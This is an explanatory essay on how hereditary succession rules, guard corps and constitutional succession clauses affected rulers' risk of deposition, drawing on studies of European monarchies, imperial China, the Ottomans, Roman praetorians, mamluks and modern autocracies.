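A king's natural death can lead to civil war. Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, studied this risk in 28 states over 800 years. They used only natural deaths because the timing of these deaths has little to do with how discontented the nobles are. A revolt can cause a deposition, so wars that follow depositions are weak evidence of the effect of succession itself.

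Civil war became substantially more likely after a monarch's natural death, but the increase was much smaller where the eldest son inherited (primogeniture). Succession wars also declined sharply when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. The evidence is stronger for the first finding than for the other two, because natural deaths make the timing of a succession close to random. Succession rules were not random, and a kingdom with primogeniture may have differed from its neighbours in many other ways.

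*The Politics of Succession* extends the argument to more than 700 rulers in 27 states. Kokkonen and Sundell's own summary, *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, reports that primogeniture was associated with longer-lived dynasties and fewer depositions and civil wars.

Lyon also writes that the king's relatives, both male and female, were more likely to support him when his eldest son was certain to succeed him. A plausible reason is that a younger brother with no real hope of the throne still had lands and rank to lose if another family took it. Konrad and Mui's barrier effect, in which an heir defends the ruler against outsiders, may therefore have applied to the whole royal family once the rule had settled who would inherit.

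### Did primogeniture make kings safer?

Kings were becoming safer long before most of Europe adopted primogeniture. Darwinian Conservatism (2025), a blog, gives Eisner's rate for the seventh century as 2,500 murders per 100,000 years of rule. The rate fell to about 1,100 by the eleventh century, when primogeniture was still rare, so something else must explain that part of the decline. It fell a further 83%, to about 190, by the eighteenth century, while primogeniture was spreading. Eisner attributes the decline partly to laws that increasingly governed how power changed hands, and partly to the doctrine that kings ruled by divine right, which made deposing one a sacrilege.

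The general decline does not by itself undermine Kokkonen and Sundell's result, because their models adjust for the trend over time. A more serious problem is Eisner's finding that murders of kings came in series, so that a king whose predecessor had been murdered was more likely to be murdered himself. Kokkonen and Sundell found the same pattern for depositions, with a hazard 80% higher if domestic rivals had overthrown the previous king. If a dynasty adopted primogeniture just after its enemies had died in a long civil war, their deaths could therefore explain the calm that followed, rather than the new law. Adjusting for the previous king's fate removes some of this problem, but it covers only one reign, and a feud could last three generations.

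The strongest reply to the charge of reverse causality would be a reason for adopting primogeniture that was unrelated to the king's strength. Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell think the Catholic Church provided one. The Church insisted on monogamy, which left kings with fewer sons, sometimes only one, and its marriage rules settled which sons were legitimate. In most societies a father's property went to all his heirs, and disinheriting all but one was far easier when there were few.

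If this is right, some kingdoms adopted primogeniture because of church law, regardless of how powerful their kings were. But Lyon rejects this history of the Church. He calls the theory behind it, by the anthropologist Jack Goody, flawed, and says it reduces an institution full of people with different aims to a single-minded "Dalek-like actor". Even if the history were correct, it would not settle the matter, because a Church that could change how kings married might also have discouraged their subjects from killing them.

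### China: secure rulers without primogeniture

Imperial China is a harder case for defenders of primogeniture, because its emperors were about as secure as European kings without it. The political scientist Yuhua Wang compiled data on Chinese rulers from 221 BC to 1911. In his summary for Broadstreet, the probability of deposition fell below 30% after the seventeenth century in China, while in Europe it stayed around 30% until the nineteenth. For Islamic rulers it reached almost 60% in the eighteenth. (These figures do not use Kokkonen and Sundell's sample, so one should not compare them with the 16% above.)

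A Chinese emperor could have many concubines as well as a wife. The average emperor had almost seven sons and could choose the one he thought most able as his successor. Only about 45% of the emperors who passed on the throne by inheritance were succeeded by their first-born son. Lyon notes that *The Politics of Succession* is "much cagier" about China than about the Islamic states, whose instability fits its argument better.

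China still fits Tullock's reasoning. An emperor normally handed the whole realm to one son, a generation younger than himself, and emperors had so many sons that a dynasty seldom ran out of them. The Chinese case counts against the claim that birth order must decide the succession. It also shows that a ruler can be secure even when his heir is not. Judging by Zhou's count, the execution of crown princes accounted for some of the emperors' safety.

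Succession may not be the main explanation for China's stability. Broadstreet's *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* dates the great improvement in rulers' security to the seventh to tenth centuries and attributes it mainly to a decline in conflict within the elite.

### Ottoman princes and sultans

The Ottoman sultans also had many sons by many women, but for the dynasty's first three centuries no rule determined which son would succeed. A sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, and when he died they competed for the throne. The winner then killed his brothers. A law code of Mehmed II, the conqueror of Constantinople, permitted these killings for the sake of order. Mehmed III had 19 brothers put to death when he became sultan in 1595.

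This system was terrible for princes and sometimes for their subjects. After the Central Asian conqueror Timur captured Bayezid I in 1402, Bayezid's sons fought one another for eleven years. But the system was fairly safe for a reigning sultan. Before 1600, only Bayezid II lost his throne to a son, when Selim I forced him to abdicate in 1512. A prince who expected a brother to win had little reason to remain loyal, but to take the throne he had to defeat several brothers as well as his father.

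The practice changed after Ahmed I spared his brother Mustafa. When Ahmed died in 1617, Mustafa succeeded him, and from then on the throne usually went to the eldest man of the dynasty. The other princes lived confined to the palace. Killings of princes became less common, but six of the nine men who became sultan between 1617 and 1703 lost the throne by force.

The pattern agrees with Kokkonen and Sundell's finding that seniority was dangerous for rulers, although the reason differed from the one Tullock gave. A confined prince had no army and few friends, so soldiers and officials usually organised the coup that put him on the throne. Rebels who want to remove a ruler but keep the monarchy need another member of the family to crown, and a palace full of adult relatives guarantees them one. The older custom had left a new sultan with no living brothers, so rebels had fewer candidates.

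### War and the survival of states

The elites who preferred adult kings had good reason to worry about foreign enemies. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states. Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself over time and found that primogeniture at first raised this risk and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. They suggest that inexperienced kings did harm at once, while the benefits of domestic peace took centuries to build up.

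The eventual fate of the states seems to favour primogeniture overwhelmingly.

| Succession rule, 1000 to 1800 | States | Still independent at the end | Conquered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture throughout | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Seniority or election throughout | 11 | 0 | 9 |

The other eight primogeniture states that disappeared did so through unions, mostly when one dynasty inherited another's lands. Of the 12 states that changed their succession rule, five survived. Four of these had practised primogeniture for centuries, and the fifth, Russia, adopted it in 1801. Poland wrote primogeniture into a new constitution in 1791, but its neighbours partitioned the country before any king succeeded under the new law.

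This comparison is less impressive partly because it counts the Holy Roman Empire among the 11 failures. Kokkonen and Sundell stop counting the Empire as a state after 1356 because, in their view, its princes then held the real power. Yet Charles V went to great trouble to pass the Imperial title to his brother in the 1550s, two centuries after the state had ended by their count. Abe (2017), in *Not All's Fair in Love and War*, finds it puzzling that the Empire and Poland-Lithuania, both elective monarchies, lasted for more than a hundred years after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

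The other is geography. Bosnia, Serbia and the Byzantine Empire fell to the Ottomans, and Kiev fell to the Mongols. None of the four practised primogeniture, but neither did their conquerors, so the lack of it alone does not explain why these states fell.

*Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) explains this with data on more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia. Where a single son inherited, rulers reigned for an average of just over 15 years, compared with about six under other arrangements. But in the cavalry armies of the Central Asian steppe, unlike the armies of settled kingdoms, commanders could ride off to join another leader, so a ruler kept them only by winning battles and sharing the plunder. A child could not do this, so a dynasty that crowned one would soon have lost its army.

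Smith scored each dynasty's reliance on steppe cavalry as 0, 1 or 2. Each additional point lowered the probability that a son inherited by about 30 percentage points. Dynasties near many battles involving such cavalry were also more likely to fall to conquerors who did not practice father-to-son succession. Away from this kind of warfare, dynasties with father-to-son succession were less likely to fall to such conquerors.

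In North India, father-to-son succession was normal until Turkic and Afghan armies conquered the region, and average reigns began to shorten around 1150. When the Bahmani Sultanate of central India later lost its steady supply of steppe cavalry and came to rely on local troops, its rulers managed to establish a custom of eldest-son succession.

The disappearance of the 11 states is poor evidence that seniority or election destroyed them. Many lay close to the steppe or to the Ottomans, and their elites may have kept these rules because they produced adult commanders, who were needed against such dangerous neighbours. The same neighbours then conquered them. Smith's results suggest that primogeniture protected kings mainly where the state could survive an incompetent one for a while.

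### What peace cost, and who paid

Under primogeniture, nobody could reject a bad king. Kokkonen and Sundell accept this, and quote the economist Mancur Olson's estimate of a "near-zero probability" that a king's son is the best person for the job, but they argue that war over the succession is worse. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability mattered only where no parliament checked him. This suggests that bad kings did harm, and that parliaments helped protect subjects from them even if they did nothing to keep kings on their thrones.

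Primogeniture also hurt royal relatives, since younger sons lost their claim to a share of the kingdom and most daughters never had one. This loss was mild compared with the Ottoman or Mughal alternatives. A disinherited prince in France could expect an estate and a title, while an Ottoman prince in the sixteenth century would probably be killed on the day his brother took power.

Monogamy created a further problem by leaving some kings without a son. The French Capetians passed the crown smoothly from father to son for some three centuries, but the direct line failed in 1328, and the dispute over whether a woman could transmit the claim led to the Hundred Years' War. Avidit Acharya and Alexander Lee find that European regions whose medieval rulers were more likely to lack male heirs are poorer today (Broadstreet also summarises this research). They argue that disputed successions destroyed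 institutions on which later growth would have depended. The finding supports the view that clear successions are valuable, but it also means that primogeniture worked only as long as the royal family kept producing male heirs.

In China, what kept rulers secure may also have kept the state weak. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* reports Wang's finding that the longest-reigning emperors ruled weakened states, while emperors of strong states had short reigns. The Tang dynasty is famous as China's golden age, yet the elite deposed five of the 12 late Tang emperors. Wang calls this the sovereign's dilemma, because an elite that can work together to run a strong state can also work together to remove its ruler. In *China's State Development in Comparative Historical Perspective*, Wang (2019) notes that later emperors reigned for longer while the state declined, and that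 it collapsed in the early twentieth century.

This contradicts Kokkonen and Sundell's view that secure kings build strong states because they expect to enjoy the results. Each account could be true in some places. If a ruler is safe because everyone accepts his heir, he has no reason to weaken his ministers and generals. But if he is safe because he has kept them divided, he has to keep doing so. Counting depositions can't show why a ruler was safe, since few are deposed in either case.

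### The surviving monarchies

Kokkonen and Sundell also followed the rulers of nine modern absolute monarchies up to 2010. Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco practised primogeniture. In Abu Dhabi, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, the royal family in effect chose the ruler, and in Jordan the king could appoint a brother.

| | Monarchs | Years of rule | Deposed by the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states with primogeniture | 11 | 244 | 0 |
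| Six other states | 33 | 535 | 11 |

If the three states with primogeniture had deposed rulers at the same rate as the other six, they would have had about five depositions. They had none, which is unlikely to be chance if each reign counts as a separate trial. But reigns in one country share a family, an army and a treasury, so the evidence is closer to a comparison of three countries with six. Four of the 11 depositions happened in Abu Dhabi.

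Events since then have neither confirmed nor refuted the pattern. Between 2014 and 2024, five rulers died in office in the six states without primogeniture, one each in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Abu Dhabi and two in Kuwait. Four half-brothers and a cousin succeeded them, and nobody deposed a ruler in any of the nine states. The lack of depositions is only weak evidence in favor of succession within the wider family, because at the earlier rate the six states would have had only one or two in those years, with about a one in four chance of none. No ruler died in the three states with primogeniture, so those years provide no new test of that rule.

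The fights that did occur were over who would be heir. King Salman removed two Saudi crown princes before giving the title to his son. In Jordan, King Abdullah II dismissed his half-brother Hamzah as crown prince in 2004 and later gave the title to his own son. In 2021 the authorities confined Hamzah to his palace over an alleged plot, which he denied. Oman adopted primogeniture by law the same year, and in 2023 the ruler of Abu Dhabi made his eldest son crown prince. Rulers in the region evidently prefer sons to brothers, but this is weak evidence that sons are safer heirs, because most fathers would prefer their sons anyway.

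The states with primogeniture also avoided depositions partly through luck. Moroccan army officers tried to overthrow King Hassan II in 1971, when cadets attacked his birthday party, and again in 1972, when air force jets fired on his plane. He survived both attempts, so neither counts as a deposition. His young son was his undisputed heir. An undisputed heir may reassure courtiers and uncles, but does little to deter officers who do not plan to crown anyone from the family.

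## Soldiers who overthrew the rulers who raised them

The officers who attacked Hassan II used cadets and jets that his own government had paid for. Every ruler needs armed men to deal with invaders and rebels, but a force strong enough to protect him is usually strong enough to remove him. A ruler who keeps his army weak to avoid a coup risks defeat. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the trade-off is often less stark.

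### When a strong army stays loyal

The usual argument is that a dangerous enemy forces a ruler to build a large army, which makes a coup more likely. McMahon and Slantchev point out that a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy. When soldiers overthrew the president of Mali in March 2012, they still faced a Tuareg rebellion.

In their model, a ruler ("she") picks a general ("he") and decides how strong an army to give him. He stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge then faces the enemy. In each fight, the chance of winning is a side's own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. The army has strength S, the enemy T and the ruler's palace defences 1. The general values supreme power at 1 and his privileges under the present ruler at b. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds, and he gets nothing else if he loses either fight. Loyalty is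 therefore worth

b × S/(S + T)

and a coup is worth

S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

He stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which is true when

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)].

So a general who would overthrow the ruler in quiet times may stay loyal if the enemy is strong enough. The table uses b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use to illustrate their model.

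| Army | Enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyalty | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty | 67% |

The 4% is so low because the ruler must win two fights, and she has a one-in-five chance in each. She must first defeat the coup, and then face the enemy without her general, whose skill supplied most of the army's strength.

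A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always choose an army that will stay loyal, although it may be weaker than she would like for the war. She is in danger when the general knows more about the enemy than she does, as soldiers often do. If she builds the army of 4 and the enemy turns out to be weak, he overthrows her. If she builds the army of 2 and the enemy turns out to be strong, she will probably lose the war. With these numbers, and ignoring the cost of the soldiers, she should build the stronger army only if she is at least 79% sure that the enemy is strong.

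The model also implies that even an insecure ruler should hire the ablest general she can find, contrary to the common view that such rulers should appoint incompetent ones. Skill, unlike troops and equipment, costs her nothing. She should preferably choose a general from a group that already does well under her rule, and give him fewer troops if she doubts his loyalty.

McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be most common during long periods of peace, when rulers and officers can most easily disagree about threats. They cite research that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as soldiers at the front having fewer chances to plot.

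Their most questionable assumption is that the general loses everything if the enemy wins. Jack Paine (2022) argues that soldiers can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight a popular uprising or a rebellion. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it may have little reason to save the old regime. If he is right, a strong enemy keeps soldiers loyal only when they expect to share the ruler's fate.

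### Soldiers with no other loyalties

In the model, the ruler makes the general more loyal by choosing him from a privileged group. Many Muslim rulers tried instead to raise soldiers who had nobody else to be loyal to. They bought boys or young men from beyond their borders, often Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam, trained them in their own households and usually freed them afterwards. Such a soldier was called a mamluk, Arabic for "owned". He had no local relatives, and his master provided his pay and his career. In the strictest version of the system, his sons could not follow him into the corps because they were born free and Muslim, so the ruler had to buy new recruits each generation.

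Blaydes and Chaney argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* that sultans with such armies had little need to bargain with local notables. As a result, few people outside the army could defend a sultan if his own soldiers turned on him.

The Ottomans adapted the system by taking Christian boys from their own Balkan subjects, converting them to Islam and training the strongest as infantry called Janissaries. Roman emperors recruited free men for their Praetorian Guard and relied mainly on money to keep them loyal.

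| | Praetorian Guard | Turkish guard of the caliphs | Mamluks of Egypt | Janissaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Free men, mostly Italian until 193 | Enslaved Turks | Enslaved boys, at first mostly Kipchak Turks | Christian boys from the Balkans |
| Family | No legal marriage during service | Wives bought by the caliph | Sons excluded from the corps | Originally no marriage during service |
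| Origin | 27 BC | About 815 | 1240s | Late 1300s |
| First killing of a ruler | AD 41 | 861 | 1250 | 1622 |
| Years until then | 67 | About 45 | About 10 | About 250 |

These corps are famous because they revolted, so they make guards seem more treacherous than most were. The Swiss Guard has served the popes since 1506 and has never overthrown one. When the troops of Charles V sacked Rome in 1527, 147 of the 189 Swiss guards died while Clement VII escaped. But a few hundred foreigners could hardly have governed the papal state, so their loyalty is weak evidence about large armies.

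### The Praetorian Guard in 193

Officers of the guard killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, and guardsmen killed Galba in 69 after he refused to pay a bonus their commander had promised. For the next 124 years, no band of guardsmen killed an emperor. Guardsmen earned far more than ordinary legionaries and expected a large gift from each new ruler. After conspirators murdered Domitian in 96, the guard demanded the execution of its commander for his part in the plot.

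Another conspiracy killed Commodus on the last day of 192. The conspirators, who included Laetus, the commander of the guard, offered the throne to Pertinax, an elderly general. The senator Cassius Dio, whose *Roman History* (Loeb translation, 1927) is an eyewitness account of these months, writes that Pertinax promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces. But Pertinax added that he would put right many distressing things, which the soldiers took to mean that they would lose the privileges Commodus had given them.

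The sources disagree about whether Pertinax paid the soldiers all he had promised. Livius' *Pertinax* states that he could pay only half. According to Dio, he paid in full, partly by auctioning Commodus's possessions, but angered the soldiers by claiming to have matched an earlier gift of 20,000. Dio also reports that Pertinax stopped them from plundering, and Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* (translated in 1961) likewise says that they longed for the violence of the previous reign. If Dio is right, the guard turned on Pertinax because he had taken away its privileges, and unpaid wages had little to do with it.

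Laetus then turned against Pertinax too. After an attempt to put a consul on the throne failed, Laetus executed many soldiers and pretended the emperor had ordered it. The others feared they would be next, and on 28 March 193 about 200 of them marched into the palace with drawn swords. Pertinax could have shut the gates or called on the night guard and cavalry, but he went out to reason with them. Most of them put their swords away. Then one man struck Pertinax and the rest joined in, killing him 87 days into his reign.

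The guard auctioned the throne that same day. Pertinax's father-in-law bid from inside the guards' camp, and Didius Julianus, a rich senator, bid from its gate. The bids rose gradually to 20,000 sesterces for each guard, and then Julianus raised his by 5,000 at once and won.

Julianus ruled for 66 days. The guard controlled Rome, but three provincial governors commanded three legions each, and one of them, Septimius Severus, marched on the city. The guardsmen, who in Dio's words "had learned to live delicately", arrested Pertinax's killers in return for a promise of safety, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death. Severus executed the killers and summoned the rest of the guard to meet him. According to Herodian, they came unarmed, in holiday uniform and carrying laurel branches. Severus's troops surrounded them, stripped them of their uniforms and banned them from coming within a hundred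 miles of Rome, while other soldiers seized the weapons in their camp.

Dio writes that Severus then opened the guard to men from all the legions, partly because he wanted better soldiers. The change did not stop the guard from killing emperors, and guardsmen murdered Elagabalus in 222.

Hunger among other troops may also have endangered emperors. Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, find that low rainfall along the north-eastern frontier predicts more assassinations. They suggest that troops who depended on local food starved and mutinied, which weakened the emperor's support. Politics could not have caused the low rainfall, so this evidence is stronger than an anecdote, but drought could also have hurt an emperor in other ways, such as by reducing his tax revenue.

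### The Turkish guard and al-Mutawakkil

Al-Mu'tasim began buying enslaved Turks around 815, before he became caliph in 833. In 836 he moved the capital from Baghdad to Samarra, where he housed them apart from the local people and bought them wives so that they would not marry into local families. In 838 officers of the older army plotted to kill him. The plot failed, and he relied on the Turks even more.

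The arrangement served al-Mu'tasim well, and he kept the Turks apart from local politics. But his successor, al-Wathiq, died in 847 without naming an heir, and within six years of al-Mu'tasim's death, Turkish commanders joined the officials who chose the next caliph, al-Mutawakkil.

Al-Mutawakkil tried to free himself from the Turkish guards. He had one powerful commander killed, recruited troops of other origins, and in 861 ordered the confiscation of estates belonging to another commander, Wasif. He also humiliated his heir, al-Muntasir, and seemed to prefer a younger son. Both the guards and al-Muntasir now had reason to act quickly. On the night of 10 December 861, Turkish soldiers led by Bugha the Younger killed the caliph, probably with al-Muntasir's knowledge, and al-Muntasir took the throne.

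He died after six months, and some people suspected the Turkish commanders of poisoning him. Soldiers deposed and killed the next three caliphs, the last in 870. These conflicts were partly about money, because the fighting reduced the tax revenue that paid the troops. Soldiers demanding their pay killed Wasif in 867, and his son Salih inherited his position. Although al-Mu'tasim had filled the corps with men who had no family claims, its leaders were passing power to their sons within two generations.

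The soldiers stopped killing caliphs for a time after 870, when the new caliph's brother, al-Muwaffaq, took charge of the army in alliance with a leading Turkish general. Perhaps it helped that the soldiers once again had a commander from the ruling family whom they knew and who depended on them.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

As-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, assembled the largest mamluk corps the country had seen. According to Johnston's blog post *The Mamluk Revolution, 1250*, slave traders were then bringing a steady stream of captives from the Black Sea. Most of the boys were between eight and ten when their masters bought them, and they forgot their first languages as they trained.

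As-Salih died in November 1249 while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death, and his mamluks fought on and defeated the crusaders at Mansura in February 1250. As-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived from Mesopotamia, gave important offices to his own followers and threatened his father's soldiers. The Egyptians captured Louis in April. On 2 May the mamluks killed Turanshah, and by the end of July one of them, Aybak, was sultan.

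The mamluks were loyal to as-Salih until he died, but they did not transfer that loyalty to his son Turanshah. The timing also fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, since the mamluks killed Turanshah only after the crusade had collapsed. Similarly, ten years later, the mamluk sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in September 1260, and a group of officers including Baybars murdered him the following month. But these officers also had other motives. Qutuz had earlier killed their former commander, and he had failed to give some of them the governorships he promised before the battle.

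Baybars took the throne. The Mamluks had no settled law of succession, and of their first thirteen sultans, only Baybars and Qalawun established secure rule and escaped deposition and murder. When a sultan died, the senior commanders often enthroned his son while they bargained or fought over who would really rule, and the winner then removed the son. In 1438, 1453 and 1461, a sultan's son inherited the throne, and the army's senior commander took it from him within about four months.

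The same rules that made a sultan's soldiers dependable put his son at a disadvantage. The son was born free and had not grown up in the barracks, so he had no comrades who owed him their support. His father's mamluks expected him to buy his own men and promote them instead. He also could not rely on inherited estates. Blaydes describes the mamluks as a corporate body that controlled most of Egypt's farmland and gave its members temporary grants, which it could take back. According to UEN Pressbooks, these grants under Baybars were only a right to collect taxes from land that belonged to the sultan. A commander who seized the throne could therefore use the land to reward his own followers.

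One family did keep the throne for most of a century. Qalawun's son al-Nasir Muhammad became sultan as a child in 1293, lost the throne twice, and recovered it in 1310 by winning over commanders in Syria. He then ruled until his death in 1341. Twelve of his descendants held the title over the next 41 years, but most were figureheads for the commanders.

The Mamluk regime lasted for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. The Mamluks kept their sons out of the corps, which protected it by making it hard for any one family to take control, but did little to protect the sultans.

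### The Janissaries from 1622 to 1826

The Janissaries served the Ottoman sultans for about 250 years before they helped to kill one. During that time they rioted over pay and backed Selim I when he forced his father to abdicate in 1512, but they also fought in most of the campaigns that built the empire. Until the early seventeenth century, the Ottoman custom of killing a new sultan's brothers left the Janissaries with few princes who could replace him.

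By then the corps had changed. The ban on marriage had broken down during the sixteenth century, and Janissaries were enrolling their sons. The government needed more infantry, so it expanded the corps from about 13,000 men in the 1560s to more than 35,000 by 1609. Inflation reduced the value of the Janissaries' pay, and many took up trades in Istanbul.

Osman II, who was 17, blamed the Janissaries for the failure of his Polish campaign in 1621. The following spring he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, and a rumour spread that he meant to raise a new army in the Asian provinces to replace them. They rebelled on 18 May 1622, brought his uncle Mustafa out of confinement to be sultan, and killed Osman two days later.

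Janissaries took part in the overthrow of four more sultans between 1648 and 1730. The next four sultans all died naturally, although by then membership of the corps was largely a hereditary privilege and people bought and sold the right to draw a Janissary's pay. Inheritance alone therefore cannot explain the revolts. The next sultan, Selim III, built a separate army on European lines. When the Janissaries and other troops rebelled in May 1807, he disbanded the new army to save his throne, but they deposed him anyway.

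Mahmud II became sultan in 1808 and survived a Janissary rising that November, partly because he had his brother killed, which left the rebels no other adult prince to enthrone. Over the next 18 years he prepared by putting officers he trusted in command of the Janissaries, strengthening the artillery and winning over the leading religious scholars. In May 1826 he announced a new drilled force, and the Janissaries rebelled in mid-June, as he probably expected. His gunners shelled their barracks and killed thousands, and he abolished the corps.

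In all four cases, the soldiers killed a ruler they suspected of planning to purge or replace them, or to take away their privileges. They resembled Zhou's heir, who rebels because he fears losing his position. But the rebels had good reason to exaggerate these threats afterwards, and nobody can now establish what Osman intended.

Some rulers reduced or replaced their guards without provoking a revolt. Vespasian, who won the civil war of 69, cut the Praetorian Guard from sixteen cohorts to nine, and Severus dismissed it in 193. Both had arrived with victorious armies of their own. Mahmud also had a rival force ready before he acted, but Osman's new army was only a rumour.

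### Rival forces in modern states

Mahmud's use of the artillery against the Janissaries was an early example of counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps armed forces outside the army's command to check the army. Modern examples include presidential guards, militarised police and militias. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this. Her 2020 book, which she summarises in *6+1 Questions* (2021), extends the study with data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

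Rival forces could make a coup harder to organise, since their officers seldom meet those of the army. They could also resist it by fighting, since the plotters might disband them if it succeeded. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of organising. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, adds that between 1950 and 2017 coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that presidential guards made capture less likely.

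Rulers who counterbalanced did not face fewer coup attempts, however. In De Bruin's data, creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year, which she attributes to resentment in the army. According to The Strategy Bridge, the increase followed the creation of militias and intelligence services, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. A presidential guard may still provoke soldiers in a particular country. Kwame Nkrumah created one in Ghana, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

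De Bruin acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, because a ruler who expects a coup is likely both to create a new force and to face an attempt. The evidence on attempts is also inconsistent. McMahon and Slantchev report that a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell found that measures such as parallel forces reduced both the risk of coup attempts and their chance of success. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, is unimpressed by how well counterbalancing prevents coups, and would like to see whether her results on coup success hold when success is measured in other ways.

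Timing may explain why some rulers create rival forces safely. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines what dictators do after a failed coup, building on research suggesting that measures against coups work only at the right moment. Vespasian and Severus, who reorganised the guard just after a victory, fit this idea.

Counterbalancing can also turn a quick coup into a war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom led to civil war but were more likely to where the military had an armed rival, as one would expect if rival forces stop coups mainly by fighting. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, found more generally that efforts to prevent coups increased the risk of civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. The army took power without bloodshed in 1963, but the 1965 attempt divided the armed forces and led to a civil war that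 killed thousands.

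## Constitutions, parties and named deputies in modern autocracies

Modern rulers have to fear their ministers and party colleagues as well as their soldiers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik found that most authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 did so by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. He counted 316 such leaders and could establish how 303 of them fell.

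| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal of a leader by insiders a coup, whether or not the army took part. His examples include the fall of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964.

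Other definitions give a lower share of irregular departures. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, the political scientist Anne Meng calls a transition peaceful only if the old leader left and the new one arrived by regular means, and finds that 44% of autocratic transitions in the same period were not peaceful. She also cites a count of coup attempts in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014, in which about half succeeded (236 of 471).

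The danger from insiders falls as a reign goes on. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked at non-monarch autocrats since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years. Of these, 31% died in office, popular revolts ousted 24%, and coups ousted only 10%. A ruler old enough to need an heir has therefore often passed the years when his colleagues were most likely to remove him. If he names a deputy at that point and then dies of natural causes in office, people may credit the deputy for safety the ruler already had.

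### Why a written rule might prevent a coup

A dictator can tear up his constitution, but Frantz and Stein (2017) argue in *Countering Coups* that a succession clause still restrains people, because it makes waiting more attractive than plotting to some of those a plot would need.

Suppose a coup needs the support of four of the six most powerful people in a regime. Without a succession rule, any four might join together, each hoping to become leader. If the constitution names one of the six as the next leader, and two others are his friends and expect promotion under him, those three do better by waiting. Only three possible plotters remain, so the coup lacks the support it needs.

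The rule also helps the elite coordinate by letting them agree in advance on whom to support. This works only if each of them expects the others to honour the rule. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that they will expect this if the deputy controls money, jobs and followers of his own, since other factions will then hesitate to challenge him. A vice president usually has such resources, but a successor who lacks them has only the written rule to support his claim.

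This arrangement makes the ruler less safe, which is the crown-prince problem again. In Meng's account, rules bind a dictator only when they strengthen someone who could replace him, so a leader who adopts them "hands the (figurative) sword to someone else while pointing it at herself". The three people outside the deputy's circle also learn from the rule that they will probably never come to power peacefully.

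### Succession rules, coups and peaceful transfers

Frantz and Stein tested their argument with several statistical models and found that dictatorships with institutionalised succession rules were less likely to face coup attempts. Since a secure dictator might both adopt rules and face few plots, they also used an instrumental variable. Valid instruments are hard to find in politics because most of what shapes a constitution, from colonial history to the strength of the army, also affects officers' loyalty.

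Meng collected data on African autocracies and found that regimes whose constitution made the vice president the successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. An earlier version of her argument, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (2017), covered 47 African countries from 1960 to 2005 and found that regimes with both a constitutional succession rule and a clearly designated successor were significantly more likely to go through several successions. Counting successions favours regimes that were durable for other reasons, because a regime has to survive its first succession to reach a second, and a long-lived regime has more time to write rules.

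Meng's leading example contrasts Guinea with Tanzania. Both became independent as one-party states with legislatures and regular elections. Guinea's constitution under President Ahmed Sékou Touré had no clear succession procedure, and he moved his defence ministers so often that they lasted less than three years on average. He died after emergency heart surgery in 1984. The army seized power before anyone had settled the succession, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution.

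In Tanzania, the constitution limited presidents to two terms and made the vice president next in line, and presidents seldom replaced their vice presidents. The founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985 in favour of a successor he had picked, and power changed hands peacefully every ten years after that. President John Magufuli's death in March 2021 tested the argument of Meng's 2020 book. His vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took the oath two days later.

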